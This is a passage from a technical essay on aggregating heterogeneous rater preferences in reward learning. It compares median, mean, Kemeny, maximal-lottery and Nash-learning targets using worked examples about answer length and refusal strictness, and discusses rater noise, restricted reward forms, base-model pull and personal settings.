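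A Kemeny ranking always puts a Condorcet winner first. If it didn't, moving the winner to the top would change only the order of pairs that include the winner, and a majority would agree with each change. This holds even if some pairs are more common than others, so the mix of pairs in the pool can't move the median out of first place as long as the labels for each pair are in proportion to the raters' true split.

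The proofs for the Copeland-style loss establish less, because neither shows that minimizing the total loss gives the Copeland ranking. One shows that the fitted gap for a single pair has the right sign. The other shows that a smooth count of wins becomes an ordinary count, but the wins are determined by the fitted scores rather than the raters' votes. In fact, if the loss becomes sharp and its penalty on large gaps becomes negligible, its average over raters also amounts to a count of contradicted choices, which is what the Kemeny rule minimizes. The difference between the two rules doesn't affect the median argument, since both put a Condorcet winner first.

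An and colleagues tested the losses on artificial preferences over five, seven and nine options. They report that the Bradley–Terry loss often missed the Condorcet winner when the preferences came from a mix of groups with different tastes, while the Kemeny-style loss always found it. The tests gave each option its own free score, so they don't show how the losses work in a large reward model. Training with the Kemeny-style loss could be difficult because it is nearly flat both when a pair is clearly in order and when it is far out of order, so a reward model that starts with a large mistake would receive little correction.

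A less drastic change is to reweight the Bradley–Terry loss. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy show that a suitable reweighting can make the fitted ranking follow the majority ranking. For rewards that must be linear in known features, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives an algorithm that ranks a Condorcet winner first.

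### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A developer can also choose outputs without giving each one a single score. One method is a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over outputs that no other distribution beats on average. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn later developed it. One distribution beats another if, when an output is drawn from each, the majority margin is positive on average. The majority margin is the share of raters who prefer the first output minus the share who prefer the second.

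For the five raters, short has a margin of 0.2 against both medium and long. Any lottery that gives weight to medium or long therefore loses on average to always choosing short. For example, a lottery that chooses medium a tenth of the time and short otherwise loses by 0.02. Always choosing short is thus the only maximal lottery. Whenever there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it all the weight, and with an odd number of single-peaked raters that winner is the median ideal. In the three-rater cycle from the start, the maximal lottery gives short, medium and long equal probability.

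Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to training. The developer fits a preference model that takes two outputs and predicts the share of raters who prefer the first. The language model then learns, usually by competing with versions of itself, to produce outputs that no rival model's outputs would beat on average. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this training targets a maximal lottery. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that Nash learning converges to the Condorcet winner when there are no cycles, while standard RLHF may converge to another response.

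The target doesn't depend on the comparison pool, because the margin between two outputs is the same however often raters saw them. But the preference model has to learn those margins from data, and it will probably be least accurate for lengths that were rare in the pool. Exact copies of an output also make no difference to a maximal lottery, although Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can.

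Small errors near the median should matter little. When raters choose the nearer of two lengths, the vote between the median ideal and a length close to it is almost even, so the preference model could easily get the winner wrong. The language model might then write 190 or 210 words instead of 200. An error about a distant length would matter more, but the median ideal usually beats distant lengths by a wider margin, so only a larger error would reverse the result. Where raters form two camps with few ideals in between, even votes between distant lengths can be close, and an error could move the weight from one camp's ideal to the other's.

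## How noise, the form of the reward and policy training move the result

In most of the examples so far, raters always pick the length they prefer, and the reward model can give any length any score. In practice, raters sometimes pick the length they like less, reward models can represent only some patterns of scores, and policy training keeps the language model close to its earlier behavior. Each of these can move the outputs away from the median ideal, even if the developer has chosen the comparison pool well.

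### Noisy choices and average utility

Let uᵢ(x) be rater i's utility from level x. Suppose the rater prefers x to y with probability

Pᵢ(x ≻ y) = σ(k(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)))

where σ is the logistic function and k measures how closely choices follow utility. If k is large, the rater almost never errs. If k is close to zero, choices are close to coin tosses. Political scientists call models of this kind probabilistic voting. *Beyond the Median Voter Theorem* (2025) gives the example of a left-leaning voter who has an 80% chance of voting for the left-wing party. Noise can undo the median result in elections too: according to *Polarization, Abstention, and the Median Voter Theorem* (2021), it may give candidates a reason to take different positions.

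The formula looks like the Bradley–Terry model, but here every rater has a separate utility. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that would justify a single score for everyone. The assumptions are that each output has one true utility, each rater judges it with some bias, and the difference between a rater's biases on two outputs varies at random from comparison to comparison. A rater who wants 900 words doesn't fit these assumptions, because they favor the longer answer nearly every time.

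For small t, σ(t) is approximately ½ + t/4. If choices are very noisy, averaging over raters therefore gives

share preferring x to y ≈ ½ + (k/4) × (ū(x) − ū(y))

where ū is the average utility across raters. The vote goes to the level with the higher average utility. The Borda score of x is then ½ plus k/4 times the gap between ū(x) and the average of ū over the pool. That pool average is the same for every level, so the pool no longer affects the ranking, and the Bradley–Terry fit peaks where average utility is highest. Majority cycles disappear as well, because averages always form a ranking. If the noise follows a bell curve instead of a logistic one, the constant is about 0.4 instead of ¼ and nothing else changes.

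*Non-spatial Probabilistic Condorcet Election Methodology* (2015) derives the same kind of vote without noise by assuming that people exert effort in proportion to what is at stake for them.

The level with the highest average utility depends on the shape of the raters' utility curves. For the seven raters from the section on Black's theorem, whose median ideal is 200 words, four shapes give these results:

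| Each rater's utility | Noisy fit peaks at |
|---|---|
| Minus the squared distance in words | 321 words (the mean) |
| Minus the squared distance in log words | 234 words (the geometric mean) |
| Minus the distance in words | 200 words (the median) |
| Bell curve with a width of 100 words | 154 words |

The first, third and fourth shapes give each rater the same ranking of lengths, so without noise the raters' choices would be the same under all three. With heavy noise, the three shapes lead to peaks at 321, 200 and 154 words respectively.

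Choices involving gambles could reveal the shape of a rater's utility curve, though developers don't normally ask raters to make them. Suppose a rater who wants 900 words can have either a 500-word answer or a coin toss between 300 and 700 words. A rater with plain-distance utility is indifferent, one with squared-distance utility takes the 500 words, and one with a bell-shaped utility curve (here 200 words wide) takes the coin toss. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) works through an equivalent case.

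Between these extremes, votes reveal neither the raters' rankings nor their average utility. Halpern and colleagues point out that vote shares identify average utility only if the chance of choosing an output rises linearly with the utility difference. Suppose k is 1 and 60% of choices favor x over y. Every rater could get 0.41 more utility from x than from y, or a fifth of the raters could get 10 more while the rest are indifferent. The average gain is 0.41 in the first case and 2 in the second.

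### Why the majority itself shifts

The table gives each rater's chance of choosing 300 words over 200. Utility is minus the squared distance from the rater's preferred length, with distance measured in hundreds of words.

| Ideal | Utility gain from 300 over 200 | Chance if k = 1 | Chance if k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −3.4 | 3% | 42% |
| 120 | −2.6 | 7% | 44% |
| 150 | −2 | 12% | 45% |
| 200 | −1 | 27% | 48% |
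| 300 | 1 | 73% | 52% |
| 500 | 5 | 99% | 62% |
| 900 | 13 | 100% | 79% |
| Average | 1.4 | 46% | 53% |

Four of the seven raters prefer 200 words to 300, but only slightly. When k is 0.1, they choose almost at random, so their votes nearly cancel out. The rater who wants 900 words still chooses 300 about four times in five. A rater with a strong preference therefore has more influence on the result than one who is nearly indifferent.

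In this example, 300 words overtakes 200 once k falls below about 0.57. At that point, raters pick the length they like less in about 19% of choices between the two. The Indian-language study implied an error rate of about 14% for a single rater. Its pairs differed in much more than 100 words of length, so a 19% error rate on this pair seems plausible.

However, the mean is a limiting case, because the approximation requires small utility differences on every pair in the pool. Even if k is 0.1, the rater who wants 900 words would almost never choose a 100-word response over a 900-word one. With a wide pool, the peak could therefore be some distance from 321 words and would again depend on which responses are in the pool.

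Taking the majority label from more raters doesn't solve the problem, because noise has changed which length gets most of the choices. Having each rater judge the same pair several times helps. If k is 0.5 and each rater judges the pair once, 300 words gets 50.9% of the choices. If each rater judges it three times and the developer keeps that rater's most common answer, the share falls to 47.8% and 200 words wins again.

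With plain-distance utility, the median ideal m wins the noisy vote for any k. Against a longer level y, every rater whose ideal is at or below m gains y − m in utility from m, and so chooses m with probability σ(k(y − m)). Each of the other raters loses at most y − m, and so chooses m with probability at least 1 − σ(k(y − m)). Because the first group is a majority, the average probability of choosing m is above one half. The same argument works for shorter rivals.

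### Linear and quadratic rewards

A developer can estimate a separate score for each option only if each one appears in many comparisons. This is possible when users vote on chatbots. Sun and colleagues cite a public ranking of 130 models based on 1.7 million comparisons, with more than 26,000 per model on average. In reward modeling, a typical output appears in just one comparison, so the score has to be a function of the output's features. Comparisons of some outputs then help estimate the scores of others.

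The simplest such function of length is a straight line, r(x) = θx, which is highest at the longest or the shortest possible answer.

Suppose the seven raters compare answers of 50, 200 and 600 words without errors. Five of the seven prefer 200 to 50, five prefer 200 to 600, and five prefer 50 to 600. A Bradley–Terry fit with a separate score for each length ranks 200 words highest, 0.625 above 50 words and 1.25 above 600. If the score must be a linear function of length, the fitted slope is negative, so 50 words scores above 200 and a one-word answer scores higher than both. The sign of the slope depends on whether longer answers win more often, with comparisons weighted more heavily when the lengths differ more.

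A quadratic reward, r(x) = ax − bx², can peak in between. Here it can match all three free scores, but it then peaks at about 282 words, a length that nobody judged. The raters would choose 200 words over 282 by four votes to three. A quadratic falls equally fast on both sides of its peak, whereas these raters' ideal lengths spread much further above the median than below it.

The range of outputs matters even more, because the developer needs outputs on both sides of a peak to locate it. If every sampled answer is longer than the median ideal, a majority prefers the shorter answer in every pair, and the majority labels give no sign of a peak. With answers of 250, 400 and 600 words, a quadratic agrees with all the majority labels if its peak is anywhere below 325 words, so peaks at 200, 20 and −500 fit equally well. Fitting the quadratic to all seven raters' individual choices doesn't help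 here, because it then peaks at about −530 words and gives the shortest possible answer the highest score.

Most reward models are more flexible than this, because they compute their scores from a language model's internal features, which can depend on length in complicated ways. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can learn to predict preferences accurately as the data grow, provided that a single smooth reward generates those preferences. That condition fails when raters have different ideals, as the previous section showed, so a more flexible reward curve can still peak at the wrong length.

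### When the fit contradicts everyone

Restricting the form of the reward can cause worse failures than a misplaced peak. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are linear in known features and raters whose preferences are linear too. In this setting, a Bradley–Terry fit can contradict the majority. The paper proves that the fit can even rank one output above another when every rater prefers the second, and that both failures extend to a broad class of similar losses.

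Their example has six outputs, but four are enough. Below, two-thirds of the raters give length a weight of 1 and formality a weight of 3. The other third give length a weight of −1 and don't care about formality. Output D is almost the same as C, but very slightly shorter and very slightly more formal. A value of zero for either feature means an ordinary level of it.

| Output | Length | Formality | Utility to two-thirds | Utility to one-third | Fitted reward |
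|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.52 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.0005 |

Every rater prefers D to C, yet the fitted reward ranks C higher. The two groups disagree about every other pair, and those pairs account for most of the loss. Fitting the two-to-one splits gives length a weight of about 0.35 and formality about 0.17. With these weights, D's small disadvantage in length outweighs its smaller advantage in formality. C and D are so alike that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

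The fit also contradicts the majority ranking (A, B, D, C), even though the larger group's own weights would reproduce that ranking. Ge and colleagues show that if the developer trains on majority labels instead, the fitted ranking matches the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can express it. But any linear method that uses only the direction of each majority vote can still violate unanimity.

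That guarantee is little help when the reward is linear in length alone, because such a reward can produce only two rankings, shortest to longest and longest to shortest. Ge and colleagues also design a rule that is consistent with both majorities and unanimity. Among the outputs that a linear reward can rank first, it gives first place to the one with the most majority wins. With length as the only feature, those outputs are the shortest and the longest, so this rule can't choose a median ideal between them either.

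Richer rewards don't remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can contradict both majority and unanimous preferences. For quadratics, their construction needs eight outputs and three raters. They also prove that small neural networks, with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters, can contradict unanimous preferences. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks, including transformers, which most language models use.

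These proofs show that failures can happen but don't estimate how often they do. The unanimity violations involve nearly identical outputs, so raters would lose little from them. A linear reward's lack of a peak seems a more practical concern, because it can drive a model to very short or very long answers.

Changing the data can make a linear fit respect unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy show that it does so if the feature differences between compared outputs all have the same size and point equally often in every direction. The fit can still contradict a majority under these conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* reports that its algorithm contradicts majority and unanimous preferences less often than the linear Bradley–Terry fit.

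### Ideal-point reward models

A developer can also build single peaks into the reward model. In an ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced, each rater has an ideal point and prefers outputs that are closer to it. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, apply the idea to language and image models. For rater i with ideal aᵢ, the chance of preferring x to y is

h(distance(y, aᵢ)² − distance(x, aᵢ)²)

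where h is an increasing function such as the logistic.

If length is the only dimension, each choice places the rater's ideal on one side of the midpoint between the two lengths. A rater who prefers 100 words to 400 has an ideal below 250. If the same rater prefers 300 words to 50, the ideal is above 175. These two choices, if error-free, narrow the ideal to a range of 75 words, and further comparisons narrow it more. A developer who estimated every rater's ideal this way could take the median directly instead of relying on a pooled reward.

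Most raters make too few comparisons for a separate estimate, so PAL uses information from other raters. It represents each ideal as a weighted average of a few shared prototypes:

aᵢ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

The weights are nonnegative and add up to one. All raters share the same prototypes, so the method estimates only the weights for a new rater. With prototypes at 80 and 900 words, for example, a rater with weights of 85% and 15% has an ideal of 203 words. No mixture of these prototypes can represent someone who wants 2,000 words. A prototype need not be the ideal of any actual rater or group.

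PAL converts each output, together with its prompt, into a point in a space that it learns from the comparisons, and it measures distance in that space rather than in number of words. Each rater has one ideal point in the space. But as answers get longer, their points may move toward a rater's ideal, then away, then toward it again, so the predicted preference over length can have two peaks. To find a rater's ideal length, a researcher would have to use the fitted model to score outputs of many lengths and see which one scores best for that rater.

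Taking a median in the learned space is also a problem because rotating the space can change the coordinate-by-coordinate median without changing the model's predictions, which depend only on distances. For a new user with no data, PAL suggests averaging the weights of known raters, which gives the mean of their ideal points instead of a median. With length as the only dimension, the seven raters' default would be 321 words.

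In a second version of the method, the prototypes vary with the prompt, so the method can represent a rater who wants short definitions but long tutorials. This version scores an output by how closely its direction in the learned space matches the rater's, instead of by its distance to a point.

Chen, Rege and colleagues report that small networks built on existing models' representations predict choices about as well as much larger reward models. They warn that existing datasets, which developers often collect under rigid instructions, hide differences between raters. Good predictions on such data are therefore weak evidence that the model has found each rater's ideal.

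### The pull of the base model

Even a reward that peaks exactly at the median ideal doesn't guarantee that the trained model writes answers of that length. The penalty in the training objective holds it near the base model, the language model before this last stage of training. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result of training:

trained(x) ∝ base(x) × e^(βr(x))

Here base(x) and trained(x) are the probabilities that the base model and the trained model produce output x, and β determines how strongly training favors high rewards. A higher reward makes an output more common relative to the base model, but doesn't necessarily make it the most common output.

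Suppose the base model writes 400-word answers nine times as often as 200-word ones. Of the seven raters, four prefer 200 words, two prefer 400, and the one who wants 300 is indifferent. Counting that rater as half a vote for each, the 200-word answer gets 64% of the vote, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.59. With β = 1, training multiplies the ratio of 200-word to 400-word answers by e^0.59, or about 1.8. The trained model still writes 400-word answers five times as often as 200-word ones.

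For a continuous example, let the base model's lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 400 words and a standard deviation of 100. Let the reward peak at 200 words:

r(x) = −(x − 200)² / (2 × 100²)

With β = 1, e^(βr(x)) is a bell curve around 200 with the same width as the base distribution. The exponents add up to

−[(x − 400)² + (x − 200)²] / (2 × 100²) = −(x − 300)² / 100² − 1

This is the exponent of a normal distribution with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of about 71, plus a constant that makes no difference. The base model and the reward have equal precision (one divided by the squared width), so the result lies halfway between 400 and 200. In general, the trained mean is the average of the two centers, weighted by precision. Because β multiplies the precision of the reward, a larger β moves the result closer to 200:

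| β | Average length | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 360 | 89 |
| 1 | 300 | 71 |
| 4 | 240 | 45 |
| 19 | 210 | 22 |

Disagreement among raters shrinks the reward gap between outputs, so training shifts the model less. In the normal example, the reward gap between 200 and 400 words is 2, which implies that 88% of raters prefer 200. The seven raters' gap is 0.59, and with a reward curve of the same shape, the trained model would average about 355 words at β = 1.

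The size of the reward gaps between outputs therefore matters as well as the outputs' ranking. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank outputs correctly. A correct ranking is enough if the developer generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, but not if training balances the reward against a penalty.

When the penalty is very weak, the base model no longer influences the result. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that the trained model then concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward. But any error in the reward also has its full effect, and Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimization can magnify errors that looked minor in the reward model.

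Training on a linear reward can produce the median rater's ideal length even though the reward has no peak there. If r(x) = −0.01x and the base model is the same, the average answer after training is 400 − 100β words long. That is 300 words at β = 1, 200 at β = 2 and 100 at β = 3, and stronger training keeps shortening the answers. The median ideal is 200 words, so a developer who stopped at β = 2 would see the right average length. Average length alone therefore can't show whether the reward model's scores peak at the median. The developer would also need to check how the reward model scores the same content at lengths above and below the median.

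## Whether the median rater's ideal is the right target

To train a model to write at the median ideal, a developer has to manage the comparison pool, the noise in raters' choices and the pull of the base model. This effort is worthwhile only if the median ideal is a good target.

The main attraction of the median rater's ideal is its stability. If each rater's preferences have a single peak on one axis, no other level can win a majority against it. Raters with extreme tastes can't move it toward themselves, even by exaggerating. Finding it also doesn't require measuring how strongly raters feel or how far apart the levels are.

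This last advantage matters most for attributes without natural units, such as strictness of refusal. Suppose three raters' ideals are a full answer, an answer with a caveat and a bare refusal, which are steps 1, 2 and 5 of the refusal ladder. The median is the answer with a caveat, however far apart the steps are. The mean is 2.67, which is closest to the partial answer. If we instead number the steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, because we think each gap is twice as large as the last, the mean is 6.33, which is closest to the explained refusal.

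How much these advantages count depends on why the developer is asking raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public whose decisions the developer has agreed to respect. If raters have authority, it matters that no majority would vote to replace the median ideal. If they only extend the designers' judgment, the designers can overrule them, and the median is at best a good estimate of what the designers want.

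### Counting losses

One objection is that a majority vote ignores how much each rater loses, so four raters who barely care can outvote three who care a great deal.

One reply is that the median does minimize a total loss, the sum of the distances between the chosen level and the raters' ideals. Suppose there are more ideals above the current level than below it. Raising the level by one word brings it one word closer to each of the ideals above and takes it one word further from the others, so the sum falls. It stops falling at the median. The mean instead minimizes the sum of squared distances,

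S(x) = Σ (x − pᵢ)²,

because the slope of S is 2 Σ (x − pᵢ), which is zero when x is the average of the ideals. For the seven raters with ideals from 80 to 900 words, the two levels compare as follows:

| Level | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words (median) | 1,350 | about 613,000 |
| 321 words (mean) | about 1,514 | about 510,000 |

Choosing between the median and the mean on these grounds means making a claim about how a rater's loss grows with distance from their ideal. If the loss is the plain distance, the hundredth unwanted word is as bad as the first. If it is the squared distance, missing by twice as much is four times as bad. Plain distance seems reasonable for answers that are too long, since each extra word takes about the same time to read, but less reasonable for answers that are too short, because a repair guide that leaves out the last step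 may be useless.

Both sums also assume that every rater loses the same amount per word of error. If the three raters who want 300 words or more lose twice as much per word as the other four, the level with the smallest total loss is 300 words, not 200. So a developer who defends the median as the level with the least total loss is making an assumption about how strongly raters feel. Defending it as the level that no majority would replace doesn't require that assumption.

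### The case for average reward

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue that a developer who trains one model for everybody should maximize the average reward across user types. Choices reveal only differences in reward, so adding 10 to every reward of one type changes none of that type's choices. They argue that it shouldn't change the collective ranking of outputs either. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards meet this requirement, which rules out maximizing the reward of the worst-off type. Weighting the types equally then gives the average.

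This proof doesn't rule out the median. Majority votes pass the same test, because they too depend only on differences within each rater's rewards. The proof doesn't cover them because they compare outputs with each other instead of combining the rewards for one output at a time.

One of the paper's examples shows what is at stake. Three equally common types of user give these rewards to summaries of different lengths:

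| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

All three types of rater have single-peaked preferences. Medium is the median ideal and beats each of the other lengths by two types to one, but it has the lowest average reward. Shirali and colleagues say that standard training, which also favors medium here, promotes mediocrity.

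The example depends on types A and B finding a medium summary almost as bad as one at the wrong extreme. If their rewards fell evenly with distance from their ideal, so that each gave a medium summary a reward of 2, medium would have the highest average, 1.67. The average also needs a common unit of reward, which in this model comes from how consistently people choose. A careful rater with mild tastes could therefore have more influence on the average than a distracted one with strong tastes.

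As the previous section showed, anonymous comparisons don't reveal the average reward, because a few strong preferences can produce the same vote shares as many weak ones. Shirali and colleagues therefore consider data that show which comparisons came from the same person. With such data, a developer can estimate how much raters differ and partly correct the result.

If one rater of each type judges every pair, the developer can find the average exactly by using only the pairs on which all the types agree. When raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the odds that all of them pick one output rather than the other depend on the sum of their reward differences. In the example, raters of the three types would agree about long and medium summaries in only about 9% of cases. When they did agree, they would choose long 73% of the time, which correctly shows that long has the higher average.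 The developer would have to discard the other 91% of the labels. The paper proves that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly on such data and finds the right answer must discard every disagreement. Fitting a separate reward model for each type uses all the labels but requires more computation and storage.

A goal that gives priority to people who do badly also requires more than one comparison per rater. Halpern and colleagues explain that a single comparison per person can't distinguish a group in which nobody cares from one split evenly between strong opposing tastes. Two comparisons per person are enough under some assumptions about how people choose. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

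### How much welfare comparisons can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how badly a developer who wants high average utility can do when seeing only comparisons. They divide the best possible average utility by the average a method achieves, and look for the population where this ratio is largest. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses according to the noisy formula from the previous section, where a larger k means more consistent choices.

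If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

This limit is about 1.08 when k is 1 and about 2.5 when k is 5. When k is 5, every method has some population in which it achieves only about 40% of the best possible average. The limit rises with k because the more consistently people choose, the harder it is to tell from their choices how strongly they prefer an output. When k is 5, people choose the better output 92% of the time if it is worth 0.5 more to them, and 99% of the time if it is worth 1 more.

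Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, ordinary RLHF's worst ratio is at least about k when k is large, which is twice this limit. With the penalty, this ratio can grow exponentially with k. Nash learning matches the limit, even when the model has to stay near the base model.

These results give some support to the median even if the goal is average utility. Without the penalty, Nash learning always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one. So when the median ideal wins the noisy majority votes, choosing it comes with the best guarantee any method can offer across all populations. This guarantee is weak, since the result could still be 2.5 times worse than the best possible. But the worst cases include populations without single-peaked preferences, so the loss may be smaller when raters have them.

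### Fifty-one against forty-nine

Suppose 51 raters want 50 words and 49 want 800. The median is 50 words and the mean is 417.5.

| Level | Miss for the 51 | Miss for the 49 | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 750 | 36,750 |
| 417.5 | 367.5 | 382.5 | 37,485 |
| 800 | 750 | 0 | 38,250 |

Measured by absolute distance from the raters' ideals, the median is only 2% better than the mean, but almost half the raters bear all of the median's loss. Measured by squared distance, the median is nearly twice as bad as the mean. If two of the 51 raters change their minds, the median jumps to 800 words, while the mean rises by only 15 words.

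Even if majority rule is the right principle, a developer should be wary of a 51–49 split over whether answers should be short. In a random sample of 100 raters, the share who want short answers has a standard error of about five percentage points. The split is therefore very little evidence of which group is larger in the population, and choosing the median is close to choosing between the groups at random.

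The mean isn't necessarily fairer than the median. An answer of the mean length, 417 words, may be too long to read at a glance and too short to explain the subject. It would then disappoint all 100 raters, while an answer of the median length would disappoint 49.

The 49 have more reason to complain if they always lose. Coyne notes that people are more willing to accept majority rule when they vote on many issues, because those who lose on one can win on another. Someone with a 49% chance of being in the minority on each of 20 unrelated prompts has less than one chance in a million of losing on all of them. But if the 49 want long answers to everything, they lose every time. Length seems to fall between these two cases, since PRISM participants favored it more in some of their conversations than in others.

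A developer at least owes it to the 49 raters who wanted longer answers to say how close the vote was and give them an easy way to get longer answers. When the attribute is length, this resolves most of the complaint, because one person can get an 800-word answer without affecting the other 99.

Caution and refusals are harder cases. Suppose 51 raters want a model to answer a question about a dangerous chemical in full, and 49 want an explained refusal. Some of the 49 may simply not want to read such things, and a personal setting would satisfy them. Others may worry about what someone else could do with the answer, and changing their own setting wouldn't address that worry. The people a misused answer would hurt may not be among the raters. But a refusal also harms honest users who need the information.

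The sum of distances is a poor guide here because it counts a step too far toward permissiveness as no worse than a step too far toward strictness. Part of the disagreement is also factual. Chemists should judge whether an answer would help someone make a poison, since a majority of non-experts can be wrong about it. How much risk to accept for the sake of honest users is a question of values, which a representative group has a better claim to decide. Coyne recommends separating the factual and value questions in rating tasks so that developers can choose suitable raters for each.

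### Whose median

The median of a developer's paid raters is not necessarily the median of its users or of the public. Here is an invented example in which people want either 50 or 800 words:

| Age | Share who want 50 words | Share of raters | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| 35 and over | 35% | 20% | 70% |

Among the raters, 55% want 50 words, so the median is 50. Among the users, only 42.5% do, so the median is 800.

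People's preferences among models do seem to vary with age. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to pairs of language models and choose between them. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

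Petrova and colleagues adjusted their overall ranking to match census data. This corrects only for recorded traits, and people who take paid online studies may still differ from others of the same age and politics. (All three researchers work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants.) The study also compared whole models, so it doesn't show that age groups want responses of different lengths. Participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner, so ordinary conversations may reveal little about how cautious people want a model to be.

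Public voting sites often can't make such adjustments. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site that collects no information about its users' age, profession or education. Many users also avoid asking about work or confidential matters because the site may publish their prompts. Votes on LMArena, a popular site for comparing models, are anonymous too. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) could group the votes only by the language of the prompt, and found pairs of models whose order reversed between languages.

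Even a representative group of raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. The English responses of 21 language models matched the values of only 41% of participants. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four responses from a model included none that leaned toward tradition, or none that leaned toward economic and physical security. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values made such responses much more common.

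Most participants' average scores were near the middle of each scale, but this doesn't necessarily support using the median as the target. Someone who chose the traditional response half the time and the secular one half the time would also score in the middle, without ever having preferred a balanced response. The study is about values, so similar work on length and caution is still needed.

Developers also influence the median by how they select raters. Many test raters against answers the developers wrote. As Coyne points out, this makes sense if raters are there to extend the designers' judgment. But if a developer removes everyone who disagrees with its view of how cautious outputs should be, the median of the remaining raters will be close to that view, and the developer can't then present that median as the public's choice.

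### One level or several

Personal settings avoid much of the conflict. With settings of 50 and 800 words, all 100 raters in the divided group get exactly what they want. A few settings also help when ideals are more spread out. If each of the seven raters uses the nearest setting, the sum of distances changes as follows:

| Settings, in words | Sum of distances |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1,350 |
| 200, 900 | 650 |
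| 150, 500, 900 | 300 |

The median is still useful because it minimizes the total distance between a shared setting and the ideals of the people who share it. Developers have to choose a default, and many people will probably never change it. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that no single set of behaviors is likely to suit everyone, but that defaults are powerful and the public should help shape them. The default matters most to people who keep it, so if those who want long answers usually change the setting, the best default length is below the median ideal of all users.

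A developer can also infer what each user wants, though this brought only a small gain in PRISM-X. Letting users choose a setting avoids the guesswork, at least for an attribute as easy to understand as length.

A developer could also train several models. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, fit a small set of reward models so that the share scoring one answer above another matches the share of raters who prefer it. For the divided group, two reward models with weights of 51% and 49% would be enough. The method doesn't require data on who made which comparison. A developer can then train a language model on each reward and show users several answers, let them pick a model, or choose a model at random in proportion to the weights. Halpern and colleagues argue for keeping the set small, partly because extreme personalization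 could reinforce people's biases and divide them further.

Random choice would be a mistake for dangerous requests. If a model answers 51% of the time, a user who asks three times has an 88% chance of getting at least one answer, so users can in effect get the most permissive model in the set. Showing several answers side by side has the same problem.

Length and formality usually suit personal settings, because the person who chooses the level is usually the one who reads the output. When many people read the same text, such as a public notice or meeting minutes, a common level makes sense, and the readers' median ideal is a reasonable choice. Warmth mostly suits personal settings too, although a developer might limit how far a model can present itself as a friend if the developer finds that this harms people over time.

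An AI's level of caution should have both a common limit and personal settings. An adult who wants fewer warnings about rock climbing mainly risks their own safety, so a personal setting seems appropriate. For requests that could endanger others, the limit should be the same for everyone. Experts should judge the danger, and a representative group should help decide how much risk is acceptable. That group's median could be a sensible starting point, but a narrow majority doesn't justify exposing other people to serious harm. Users could still choose a stricter level, as a parent might for a child's account.
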